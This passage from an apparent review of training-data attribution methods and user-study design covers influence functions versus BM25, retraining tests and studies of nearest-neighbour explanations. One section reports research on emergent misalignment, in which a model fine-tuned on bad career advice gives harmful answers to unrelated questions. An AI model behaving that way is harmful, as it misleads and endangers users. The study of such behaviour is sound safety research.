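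Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents that copy the phrasing of the test questions but describe irrelevant functions. TRAK's score fell to nearly zero at every $N$. The low score is a failure if the aim is to find documents that state the fact, but less clearly so if the aim is to find influential documents. The distractors are the only documents that show the model how to answer questions in that format, so they may well have affected its answers. Their effect could be measured by retraining the model without them.

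To find out why the gradient methods failed, the researchers split each document's score into contributions from its tokens. The evidence for a fact was in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document drowned it out. The loss function made this worse. Suppose the model gives the next token a probability $p$. The standard loss is $-\log p$, and one alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

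$$\nabla \ell_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \ell_{\text{log-odds}}$$

A model that has learned a fact well assigns high probability to the token that states it. At $p = 0.99$, the standard loss multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. For an arbitrary word with probability 0.3, the factor is 0.7, which is 70 times as large. The standard loss therefore gives less weight to the tokens that the model learned best, which are often the ones an evaluator wants to find.

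In the hardest version of the function task, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the gradient dot product scored 0.01. Averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. However, the number of tokens is a new setting to tune, and the rules task worked best with more than ten. With real training data, an evaluator would have no list of correct documents to tune it on.

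These changes also helped the methods find text that affected the answers. On the real facts from Akyürek and colleagues, the researchers removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy dropped. At the largest removal size, using log-odds increased the accuracy drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Earlier comparisons with BM25 may therefore have underrated gradient-based methods because of how researchers computed the gradients.

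Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to distinguish text that supports a response from text that only shares its topic. Language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, along with paraphrases and "anti-documents". An anti-document keeps an article's topic, name and much of its wording, but deletes or changes the facts needed to answer the test questions. The researchers trained nine language models on this material, asked them questions and ranked the documents for each response.

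The best of eleven retrieval baselines put a valid source in the top ten for 55.7% of plain questions, averaged over the nine models. When the researchers rewrote the questions to be indirect, this dropped to 12.0%. A small network they trained to rank true sources above anti-documents scored 77.2% on the plain questions and 17.7% on the indirect ones.

DataDignity doesn't show whether BM25 or gradients work better, because its baselines include neither BM25 nor a gradient-based influence method. It also tests only whether a document supports the response. The language models were apparently trained on the anti-documents too, so an anti-document may have strengthened a model's association between a name and a topic, but citing it always counts as a mistake. Li and colleagues warn against taking a high rank to show what caused the response.

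### Removing a property and retraining

The benchmarks above assume that the evaluator knows which training text taught the model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by retraining models before they scored any attribution method. They used small GPT-2 models and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, and studied facts and four grammatical phenomena.

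1. Isolate a property by finding every training sentence that has it, such as every sentence in which a reflexive like "himself" refers back to the subject.
2. Train one model on all the text and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score the training sentences for each of these items and check how many of the top ten have the property.

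For the third step, they mainly used a contrast. The sentence $s^+$ is correct, as in "The boy hurt himself", and $s^-$ differs from it only in the property, as in "The boy hurt herself". If $I(z, s)$ is the influence of training sentence $z$ on sentence $s$, then the score is

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

The subtraction cancels influence that applies equally to both, such as the influence of other sentences about boys. The table gives the best result among three gradient-based methods for the largest grammar model and the two models used for facts.

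| Property | Best precision among the top ten | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in "which" questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About level |
| Words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Lower |
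| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

BM25 is perfect on reflexives because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the contrast amounts to a search for one word. The same approach works poorly on facts. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the contrast is a search for "France", and BM25 scores sentences about France much the same whether or not they mention Paris. It did much better on facts when it searched for the whole correct sentence.

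Precision for reflexives was 30%, but many of the other top sentences had a related construction, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the subject. Such a sentence could count as a correct citation if the question is what helped the model learn the grammar, but not if the user wanted to see reflexives.

The second step worked less well for facts, so those results need more careful interpretation. Without the sentences that used words like "anymore" with a negation, the largest model's accuracy on that phenomenon fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts with at least ten supporting sentences in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but these figures imply that it also got about 160 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute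 these gains to interference. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can make Prague the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

They trained each model only once, though, so random variation between runs may account for some of the 261. Training the full model a second time would give an idea of how many.

For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences from K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, mentioned both entities in a fact, and another 66% mentioned just one. Some of the sentences with one entity probably ranked highly because dividing each gradient by its length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Others may be real causes of the model's prediction, since sentences about Paris alone can make "Paris" a more likely answer to many questions.

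The third step also counts a sentence as correct only if it mentions both entities. But when the researchers prepared the filtered training set, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, provided that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Removing those sentences was part of the change that made the model lose the fact, so the 35% and 26% figures may understate how well the methods found the text that influenced the model.

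An ordinary user also can't use the contrast, because they have one answer and don't know which alternative to compare it with. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, "there" sentences and "which" questions, but it was not enough for reflexives or words that need a negation. All of these results come from small models trained once each, so the differences between phenomena are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

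### Influential examples that nobody can recognise

When a model states a fact, a reader has some idea of what the influential text should contain. This is harder to guess for a broader behaviour, such as a tendency to give harmful answers. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad material, such as wrong career advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which pieces of bad advice were responsible.

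The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. Another language model judged about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 test questions to be misaligned. The researchers ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of them and retrained. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. They trained 12 models for each filter.

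| Fifth of the training examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, but removing one fifth of them made the model safer, while removing a different fifth made it less safe. The classifier's harmfulness ratings predicted an example's effect less well than the influence scores did. The influence scores had an advantage because the researchers computed them from the test questions, which the classifier never used. But influence scores computed from only half of the questions showed the same pattern on the full set.

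To find out what the influential examples had in common, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

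Another test also showed that a method can be better at recognising bad examples without being better at finding influential ones. On an equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. Jiao and colleagues found a related weakness in embedding similarity when they looked for a few unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On Llama 3.1-8B, its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.989 to 0.585 when they added safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless examples, while WildGuard's barely changed (0.827 to 0.817). The refusals resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style but teach the opposite behaviour.

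Influence also depended on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but rankings from different models sometimes correlated negatively. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores was generally less effective than using OLMo's own. BM25 and a harmfulness classifier would give every model the same ranking, so they can't capture these differences.

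### Which result answers which question

"BM25 beats influence functions" and "influence functions beat BM25" can both be true, because the studies behind them measured different things.

| Question | Suitable test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Which training passages state what the model said? | Check whether the top passages state it | BM25 and text embeddings do best on real facts, but BM25 can lose when the wording differs |
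| Which passages would make the answer more likely if the model trained on them again? | Tail-patch | TrackStar beats BM25, Gecko and even sentences that state the fact |
| Which examples does the model's behaviour depend on? | Remove them and retrain | Influence beats a harmfulness classifier and a readable rubric, and log-odds improve gradient methods |
| Do the top passages have the property that the model learned from? | Retrain without the property, then check the ranking | It varies from 86% for "there" sentences to 26% for facts from Wikipedia |

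BM25, a keyword search method, is a useful control in all four tests. If a metric finds supporting text no better than BM25 does, its success is not evidence that the metric reflects the model. In a retraining test, the evaluator can remove the metric's top passages in one run and the same number of BM25's top passages in another, then compare the effects. If removing the metric's passages has no more effect, BM25 does at least as well with less computation.

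A user who wants to verify that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw needs a passage that states this, whether or not it affected the model. Someone investigating why the model labeled a French word as English needs the passages that influenced that answer, even if they look irrelevant. The software could show both lists, one headed "Training text that supports this answer" and the other "Training text that probably affected this answer". With a single list headed "Sources", the reader would have to guess which kind of text it contained.

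## How to design a user study

Only one of the tests so far, Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, involves people. The others can't show whether cited examples help anyone decide better. That takes a user study, which few researchers run. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found only 128 papers, or 0.70%, that did, and 13 of those didn't report how many people took part.

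Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to show doctors three cited photographs beside the skin classifier's answer. The first choice in designing a user study is what to ask the doctors to do.

### The task

| Task | What it measures | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | How well people can anticipate the model, including its mistakes | Representation claim, indirectly |
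| Accept or reject the model's answer | Whether the examples improve individual decisions | Evidence claim |
| Find the model's faults | Whether the examples reveal a problem such as a shortcut | Representation claim, or the causal claim if participants choose training examples to remove and retraining fixes the fault |
| Rate the explanation | Plausibility | None of the three |

The prediction task can be too easy. If a new photograph appears with three cited photographs labelled "malignant", participants can copy the label. With Grad-Cos, which tends to cite examples from the predicted class, they would nearly always be right.

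*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) avoided this problem in two ways. In its forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the true label. In its counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

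Hase and Bansal credited any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but practice could also have contributed. A second group that repeated the test without explanations would show how much people improve from practice alone.

For the fault-finding task, the evaluator could give some doctors a classifier that relies on rulers and others one that doesn't, then ask each doctor whether their classifier has a fault and, if so, what it is. The evaluator needs the sound classifier because a doctor who distrusts every classifier would detect every fault. The influence rankings in Adebayo and colleagues' study seemed to encourage such distrust.

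### Controls

The usual control is to show the model's answer without an explanation, which *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found in most of the studies it reviewed. This control is necessary, but it can't show whether the relevance metric matters. Any three photographs of malignant lesions would remind doctors what such lesions look like, give them something to compare with the mole, and perhaps slow them down.

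A second control should therefore show three random training photographs of the predicted class, with a new selection for each case. A third control should show the photographs of that class that are nearest in raw pixels, to measure the effect of visual resemblance alone. The figures below are invented.

| Shown beside the model's answer | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
| Three random photographs of the predicted class | 79% |
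| Three nearest photographs of that class by raw pixels | 80% |
| Three photographs cited by the metric | 82% |

Of the 8-point difference between the first and last rows, 5 points come from seeing any examples of the class, 1 from visual resemblance, and 2 from what the metric takes from the model. Someone running a study with only those two rows would attribute all 8 points to the metric.

The layout should be the same in every condition, and the heading should be true in all of them. "Training photographs labelled malignant" works, but "Similar photographs" would be false for randomly chosen photographs. If the metric also selects photographs from other classes, the random photographs need the same mix of labels, because a "benign" photograph beside the answer "malignant" is itself a reason to doubt the answer. If the software shows the model's confidence with the examples, one group should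 see the confidence alone, as in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024).

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a similar control for written explanations, which was to show an explanation written for a different case. The task was to judge the size of a model's error. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the matching one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence, although the evidence that mismatched ones did so was borderline.

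### Outcomes and the mix of cases

Decision accuracy combines two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. Wrongful rejection, often called under-reliance, is rejecting the answer when it is right. Suppose that without examples, people accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and that with examples they accept 95% and 70%. If there are only two classes, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so

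$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $p$ is the share of cases the model gets right and $a$ is the acceptance rate for right or wrong answers.

| Cases in the study | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on 80 of 100 | 64 + 10 = 74% | 76 + 6 = 82% |
| Model right on 50 of 100 | 40 + 25 = 65% | 47.5 + 15 = 62.5% |

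People behave the same way in both rows, but the examples help in the first and hurt in the second. The 15-point gain on right answers cancels the 20-point loss on wrong ones when the model is right on about 57% of cases. An evaluator can therefore change the conclusion just by changing the share of cases in the study that the model gets wrong.

Studies often show participants a higher share of mistakes than the model usually makes. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, used a classifier with over 90% accuracy but chose images so that it was right on only 70% of them. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), the classifier was wrong on 43% of the cases shown. Adding mistakes is useful because people who trust every answer from a near-perfect model are usually right, so a study of such a model would hardly detect misplaced trust (*Evaluating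 the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

The solution is to include plenty of mistakes, report the two acceptance rates separately, and calculate accuracy for the error rate expected in use. This calculation assumes that the acceptance rates stay the same when mistakes become rarer. The rates may change, especially if participants find out after each case whether the model was right, so it is worth testing more than one proportion of mistakes.

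Accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. When the model is right on 80 of 100 cases, the examples keep participants from rejecting 12 right answers but lead them to accept 4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the examples do more harm than good, even though accuracy rises by 8 points.

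It also helps to compare participants' scores with what the simplest strategy would score. In Glasgow and colleagues' study, participants predicted a classifier's output. Assuming it was always right would have scored 14 out of 20. In the last block, participants who saw each image's four nearest neighbours averaged 14.3, and those who didn't averaged 12.8. Seeing the neighbours clearly helped, but it raised the average barely above the simple strategy's score.

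A doctor who accepts the model's answer may not have relied on it, because she might have already decided on "malignant" and ignored the software. The evaluator can ask for a diagnosis before showing the model's answer, and then measure reliance only in cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differs from the model's, as in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

Time and confidence are useful secondary outcomes. Median times are safer than means because a few online participants leave the study open while they do something else. Researchers should compare confidence in right and wrong decisions, since higher confidence in wrong ones is harmful. Confidence and performance can also move in opposite directions. In Glasgow and colleagues' study, people who saw neighbours made better predictions but were slightly less confident in them (4.75 versus 4.89 on a seven-point scale).

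### Participants, sample size and choice of cases

Most people recruited online can't diagnose moles, so a study of mole diagnosis with them would show how people use examples when they can't check the answer themselves. The results may not apply to dermatologists. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* varied expertise by testing people on both familiar digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Experts aren't necessarily harder to mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which examples supporting wrong advice misled experts more than non-experts.

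The sample size depends on the smallest difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ participants, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores. The following results use the invented figures in the controls table and assume $\sigma$ is 12 points.

| Comparison with the metric's examples | Difference | Participants per condition |
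|---|---|---|
| No examples | 8 points | 36 |
| Random examples of the same class | 3 points | 256 |
| Nearest by raw pixels | 2 points | 576 |

A study large enough to show that examples help may be far too small to show that the metric helps. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 finding that the median user study at leading venues such as the human-computer interaction conference CHI had 20 participants. Hase and Bansal collected roughly 200 responses for most methods, but their 95% intervals were about ±10 points.

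More participants can't make up for too few cases. *CoProNN* (2024) used a pool of 24 bee photographs, and the model was wrong on four of them, so any conclusion about over-reliance rests on those four images, however many people judged them.

The researchers also chose those four so that the explanation matched the wrong species. That is a demanding test of whether people notice mistakes, but it can't show how often such explanations would mislead them in practice. To measure that, the evaluator must draw cases at random from the model's right and wrong answers before seeing their explanations. How the cases are chosen can change the result. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), explanations tailored with human input reduced over-reliance when the researchers drew cases at random, but not when they used a fixed set.

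Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should specify the cases, the main outcome, the comparisons, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. The CoProNN study excluded anyone who classified fewer than four of ten images correctly, a limit based on a pilot study. Excluding people by their score can hide harm, because people whom the explanations misled are more likely to fall below the limit. Attention checks unrelated to the task avoid this problem.

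### When ratings and proxy tasks mislead

Ratings and prediction tasks cost less than studies of real decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether they lead to the same conclusions as those studies. In the decision task, participants judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients.

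In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer, as a proxy for the real task. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
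| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real decisions: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The proxy task did not reveal the 15-point difference on the AI's mistakes. Ratings from the real task were misleading, because people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists even though the lists made them worse at catching those mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making real decisions can ignore them.

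Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 other people made the real decisions while describing their thoughts, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's answer may also make them think harder. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people decided most accurately when they had to answer first. If doctors won't have to answer first in practice, some participants in the study shouldn't have to either.

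Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, they compared only two kinds of explanation on one task, and the differences in trust were small. They also had no control with random meals, so the 15 points can't be attributed to similarity. Over all cases, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 75% for a strategy of accepting every answer.

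Other studies give reasons to distrust ratings. Hase and Bansal estimated that when someone rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 on a seven-point scale, their chance of correctly predicting a text classifier's output changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more connected to the AI were more accurate (correlation of 0.26) but also over-relied on it more (0.22).

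### Models as stand-ins for participants

Multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, could make user studies much cheaper if they responded as people do. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 such models adapted versions of five published studies. For four of the studies, the researchers checked whether the models ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as people did. For the fifth, the loan study, they checked whether the models, like people, were less willing to make larger changes.

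| Study | Task | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learn a rule from examples and apply it to new cases | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Predict whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0.67 |
| Engagement | Rate how likely one is to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Model improvement | Edit the training data of a diabetes classifier | 0.57 |
| Loan advice | Rate one's willingness to make changes to get a loan | 0.51 |

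The overall average correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because the teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies each compared only three conditions. With only six possible orders, a random order has a 50% chance of correlating at 0.5 or more with the human one.

The reliance study is the most relevant to cited examples. In the original, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people did best with similar examples, next best without AI and worst with feature importances. Only four of the 14 models reproduced that order exactly. The control had neither examples nor AI advice, so the comparison mixes their effects. Kenny and colleagues chose the examples by distance between inputs, so the result doesn't apply to metrics that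 use a model's embeddings or gradients.

On a second reliance task, guessing professions from biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could hardly improve their answers. Results were also poor in the model-improvement study, where two Claude models had correlations of −0.5 and only five of the 14 models had a 95% interval entirely above zero. The differences between conditions in the human study were small, which probably made their order harder to reproduce. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, more models matched the human order when the human difference was larger (correlation 0.54).

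Models standing in for people are therefore least reliable for close comparisons, such as between the metric's examples and random ones from the same class. Collecting more responses from the models wouldn't solve this, because a model can be consistent and still differ from people. With 100 responses, the models already recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings from their own full data.

The problem also arises outside studies of explanations. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared models' ratings of videos with those of 673 people. The models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other, and the models' ratings were lower and closer to the middle of the scale. Kenny and colleagues recommend using stand-ins alongside user studies, not in place of them. For the skin classifier, a stand-in could help catch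 confusing instructions or rule out a poor layout before any doctors take part.

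## What user studies have found

When people can't easily tell the classes apart, showing them nearest neighbours tends to make them accept the model's answer more often, whether it is right or wrong. With everyday objects, neighbours can also help people notice mistakes. Two recent studies improved on plain neighbours, one by showing more typical examples and the other by adjusting each example to match the case. Few of these studies checked whether the examples reflected the model.

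### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people recruited online to accept or reject the answers of an image classifier, ResNet-34. About half of them judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object and animal, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw 30 photographs with the model's answer and its confidence. One group saw only this information, three groups also saw a heatmap, and another group also saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph being judged in the network's last convolutional layer.

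Before each question, everyone saw three random training photographs of the predicted class. This works much like the random-example control in the previous section, except that the neighbour group saw six photographs, three of them next to the case.

The table gives the results for ordinary photographs, half of which the model got wrong. Grad-CAM is one of the heatmap methods.

| | No explanation | Grad-CAM heatmap | Three nearest neighbours |
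|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: right answers accepted | 85.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet: wrong answers rejected | 60.8% | 59.4% | 63.3% |
| Dogs: right answers accepted | 75.1% | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| Dogs: wrong answers rejected | 41.7% | 39.5% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped a little with both kinds of answer. In one example, the model classified a photograph of a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, so they seemed to support the wrong answer.

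The study also included adversarial photographs, which the researchers altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Across all photographs, ImageNet accuracy was 76.1% with neighbours and 72.4% with no explanation, a difference with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 7 points. On dogs, accuracy was 57.2% with neighbours and 61.7% without. The researchers report this loss as statistically significant, although their means and spreads imply a difference of only 1.7 standard errors.

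The gain on ImageNet errors came mostly from mistakes where the model's confidence was already low. When its confidence was below 0.3, people rejected 88.6% of its wrong answers with neighbours and 78.6% without. When its confidence was at least 0.8, the figures were 44.8% and 43.2%. Each figure rests on only about 100 responses, so neighbours may still have a moderate effect on confident mistakes. But explanations are most needed for those mistakes, because a low confidence score already gives people a reason to doubt the others.

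The dog results depend heavily on the mix of cases.

| Dog photographs | Share the model got right | No explanation | Three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in the study, including adversarial | One third | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Ordinary ones in the study | Half | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary ones, weighted to match the full dataset | About 77% | Below 81.1% | 82.9% |

The 81.1% in the last row is the score of a simple rule that accepts any answer above a fixed confidence. Only people with neighbours beat this rule. So the same experiment supports both "neighbours hurt" and "neighbours help". However, 71% of the weight in the favourable estimate comes from a single group of 50 photographs that the model got right with high confidence. People accepted 97.5% of the model's answers for these photographs with neighbours and 86.7% without.

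### Birds and over-reliance

A year later, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, ran a larger study with 709 people, about 60 for each method and dataset. Participants again accepted or rejected answers, half of which were wrong, this time for ImageNet photographs or 200 bird species.

The main difference was that most of the classifiers now used the cited examples to make the prediction. One found the 20 training images nearest to the case in a ResNet-50's embedding and took a vote. It then showed up to five of those images, all from the winning class. Two others took the 50 nearest images and reranked them by comparing small patches, such as a wing with a wing. They drew boxes around the five pairs of patches that decided the ranking. The comparison group saw an ordinary ResNet-50's answers and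 confidence.

These are the results for birds. CHM-Corr is the more successful of the two patch methods. The acceptance rate for nearest neighbours is calculated from the published figures for overall accuracy and rejected mistakes. The last two columns are calculated from each classifier's normal accuracy, which was between 83% and 86%.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy at the normal error rate | Accepting everything |
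|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

In the study, CHM-Corr did best and nearest neighbours did worst. At the normal error rate, the order would reverse if people behaved the same way when mistakes were rarer. People with nearest neighbours would then be the only ones to do better than accepting every answer, because they accept nearly all the right ones. CHM-Corr would still be better for someone who mainly needs to catch mistakes, since its users caught 53 out of 100, compared with 33 for nearest neighbours.

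Nguyen and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours mislead people because they resemble the input image whether or not the classifier's answer is right. The patch methods showed more varied images, which gave people more evidence against a wrong answer. In one case, both classifiers misidentified a bird as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the answer, and all three who saw the patch explanation rejected it.

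When the researchers hid the boxes but kept the patch method's neighbours, accuracy on birds fell from 69.7% to 65.7% for CHM-Corr and from 67.6% to 64.1% for the other patch method. This fits a drawback listed in *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users: similar examples are easy to understand but don't highlight the features to compare. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, probably because people need less help finding those features on everyday objects such as toasters than on birds.

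Showing people other possible answers can also give them evidence against a wrong one. *PCNN* (2023) compared two displays of five neighbours each, again with bird photographs and a classifier built on ResNet-50. In one display, all five neighbours came from the predicted species. In the other, each came from a different top-ranked species. Participants judged 30 photographs drawn from a pool in which half of the model's answers were wrong, and they saw no confidence scores. The study reports that neighbours from several probable species improve people's accuracy. They let a person notice when the second-ranked species matches the bird better, which isn't possible if every example comes from the top-ranked species.

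### Typical examples instead of near ones

In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, Ford and Keane found that people struggle to use neighbours when they don't know the subject. In a later study, *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), they tried to make mistakes easier to notice by choosing examples more typical of the predicted class. They used a convolutional neural network that classified digits from the Kannada script, which the participants couldn't read.

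The method first finds regions of the image that matter to the network's predictions for each digit and keeps up to seven of them as masks $M_i$. It then takes the median of each pixel over all training images of digit $c$, which gives a typical image $P_c$. A training image $x'$ of that digit gets the score

$$L(x') = \sum_{i} \lVert M_i \odot (x' - P_c)\rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ keeps only the pixels inside the mask. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

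The case doesn't appear in this formula. According to one part of the description, the method ranks all training images of the predicted digit, so every case that the model classifies as a "4" would get the same three examples. According to another part, the method first shortlists images close to the case, so the case would affect only the shortlist. Either way, the final choice depends on how typical an image is, so these are hardly similarity-based explanations in the usual sense. The chosen examples were farther from the case than ordinary neighbours (average distance 6.87, compared with 4.92) and closer to the typical image (4.14, compared with 5.55).

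In the user study, 98 participants judged 36 digits, half of which the network had misclassified. One group saw the typical examples, and the other saw three nearest neighbours chosen using the network's activations and output weights.

| | Typical examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong answers (1 = incorrect, 5 = correct) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of right answers | 4.33 | 4.35 |
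| Correct judgments | 70% | 65% |
| Incorrect judgments | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per digit | 12.9 | 15.7 |

The typical examples made people more critical of wrong answers without making them more critical of right ones. Neither set of neighbours in the bird study had this effect. People also spent almost three seconds less on each digit when they saw the typical examples. However, the gain in correct judgments was modest, at 5 points with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10 points.

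The gain is likely because nearest neighbours make mistakes hard to notice. If the model classifies an odd-looking 6 as a 4, the nearest training images labelled "4" will be odd-looking 4s that resemble the 6. Three ordinary 4s make the mismatch easier to see. But random images of the predicted digit, or the median image alone, might do the same. Ford and Keane tested neither, so the study doesn't show that the masks contributed anything. It also had no comparison group without examples. Since neighbours made people worse at rejecting mistakes on dogs and birds, some of the improvement could come from removing that harm.

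### Adjusting the examples to fit the case

The examples so far were pictures, which people can compare at a glance. Houses described by six attributes are harder to compare. Estate agents start from the price of a similar property and add or subtract an amount for each difference. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to explanations of models that predict numbers, such as house prices and salaries.

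They compared four ways of turning cited examples into an estimate for the case:

- a weighted average of the examples' actual values, with more weight on the more similar ones
- a linear regression fitted to the examples
- linear adjustments, which change each example's value at a constant rate per unit of each attribute
- trace adjustments, which move from the example to the case in small steps and follow the model's predictions along the way

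The trace is a chain of straight segments. The researchers fitted it to match the model's predictions, with penalties for changing many attributes at once, changing the same attribute twice, reversing direction and taking uneven steps. The penalties make the trace easier to read but can make it less accurate.

A screenshot in the paper shows how this works for one house.

| | Example A | Example B |
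|---|---|---|
| Actual price | $600,000 | $710,000 |
| Adjustment for living area | −$76,800 | −$98,700 |
| Adjustment for distance to downtown | +$44,800 | +$47,900 |
| Other adjustments | +$2,800 | +$3,100 |
| Adjusted price | $570,700 | $662,300 |
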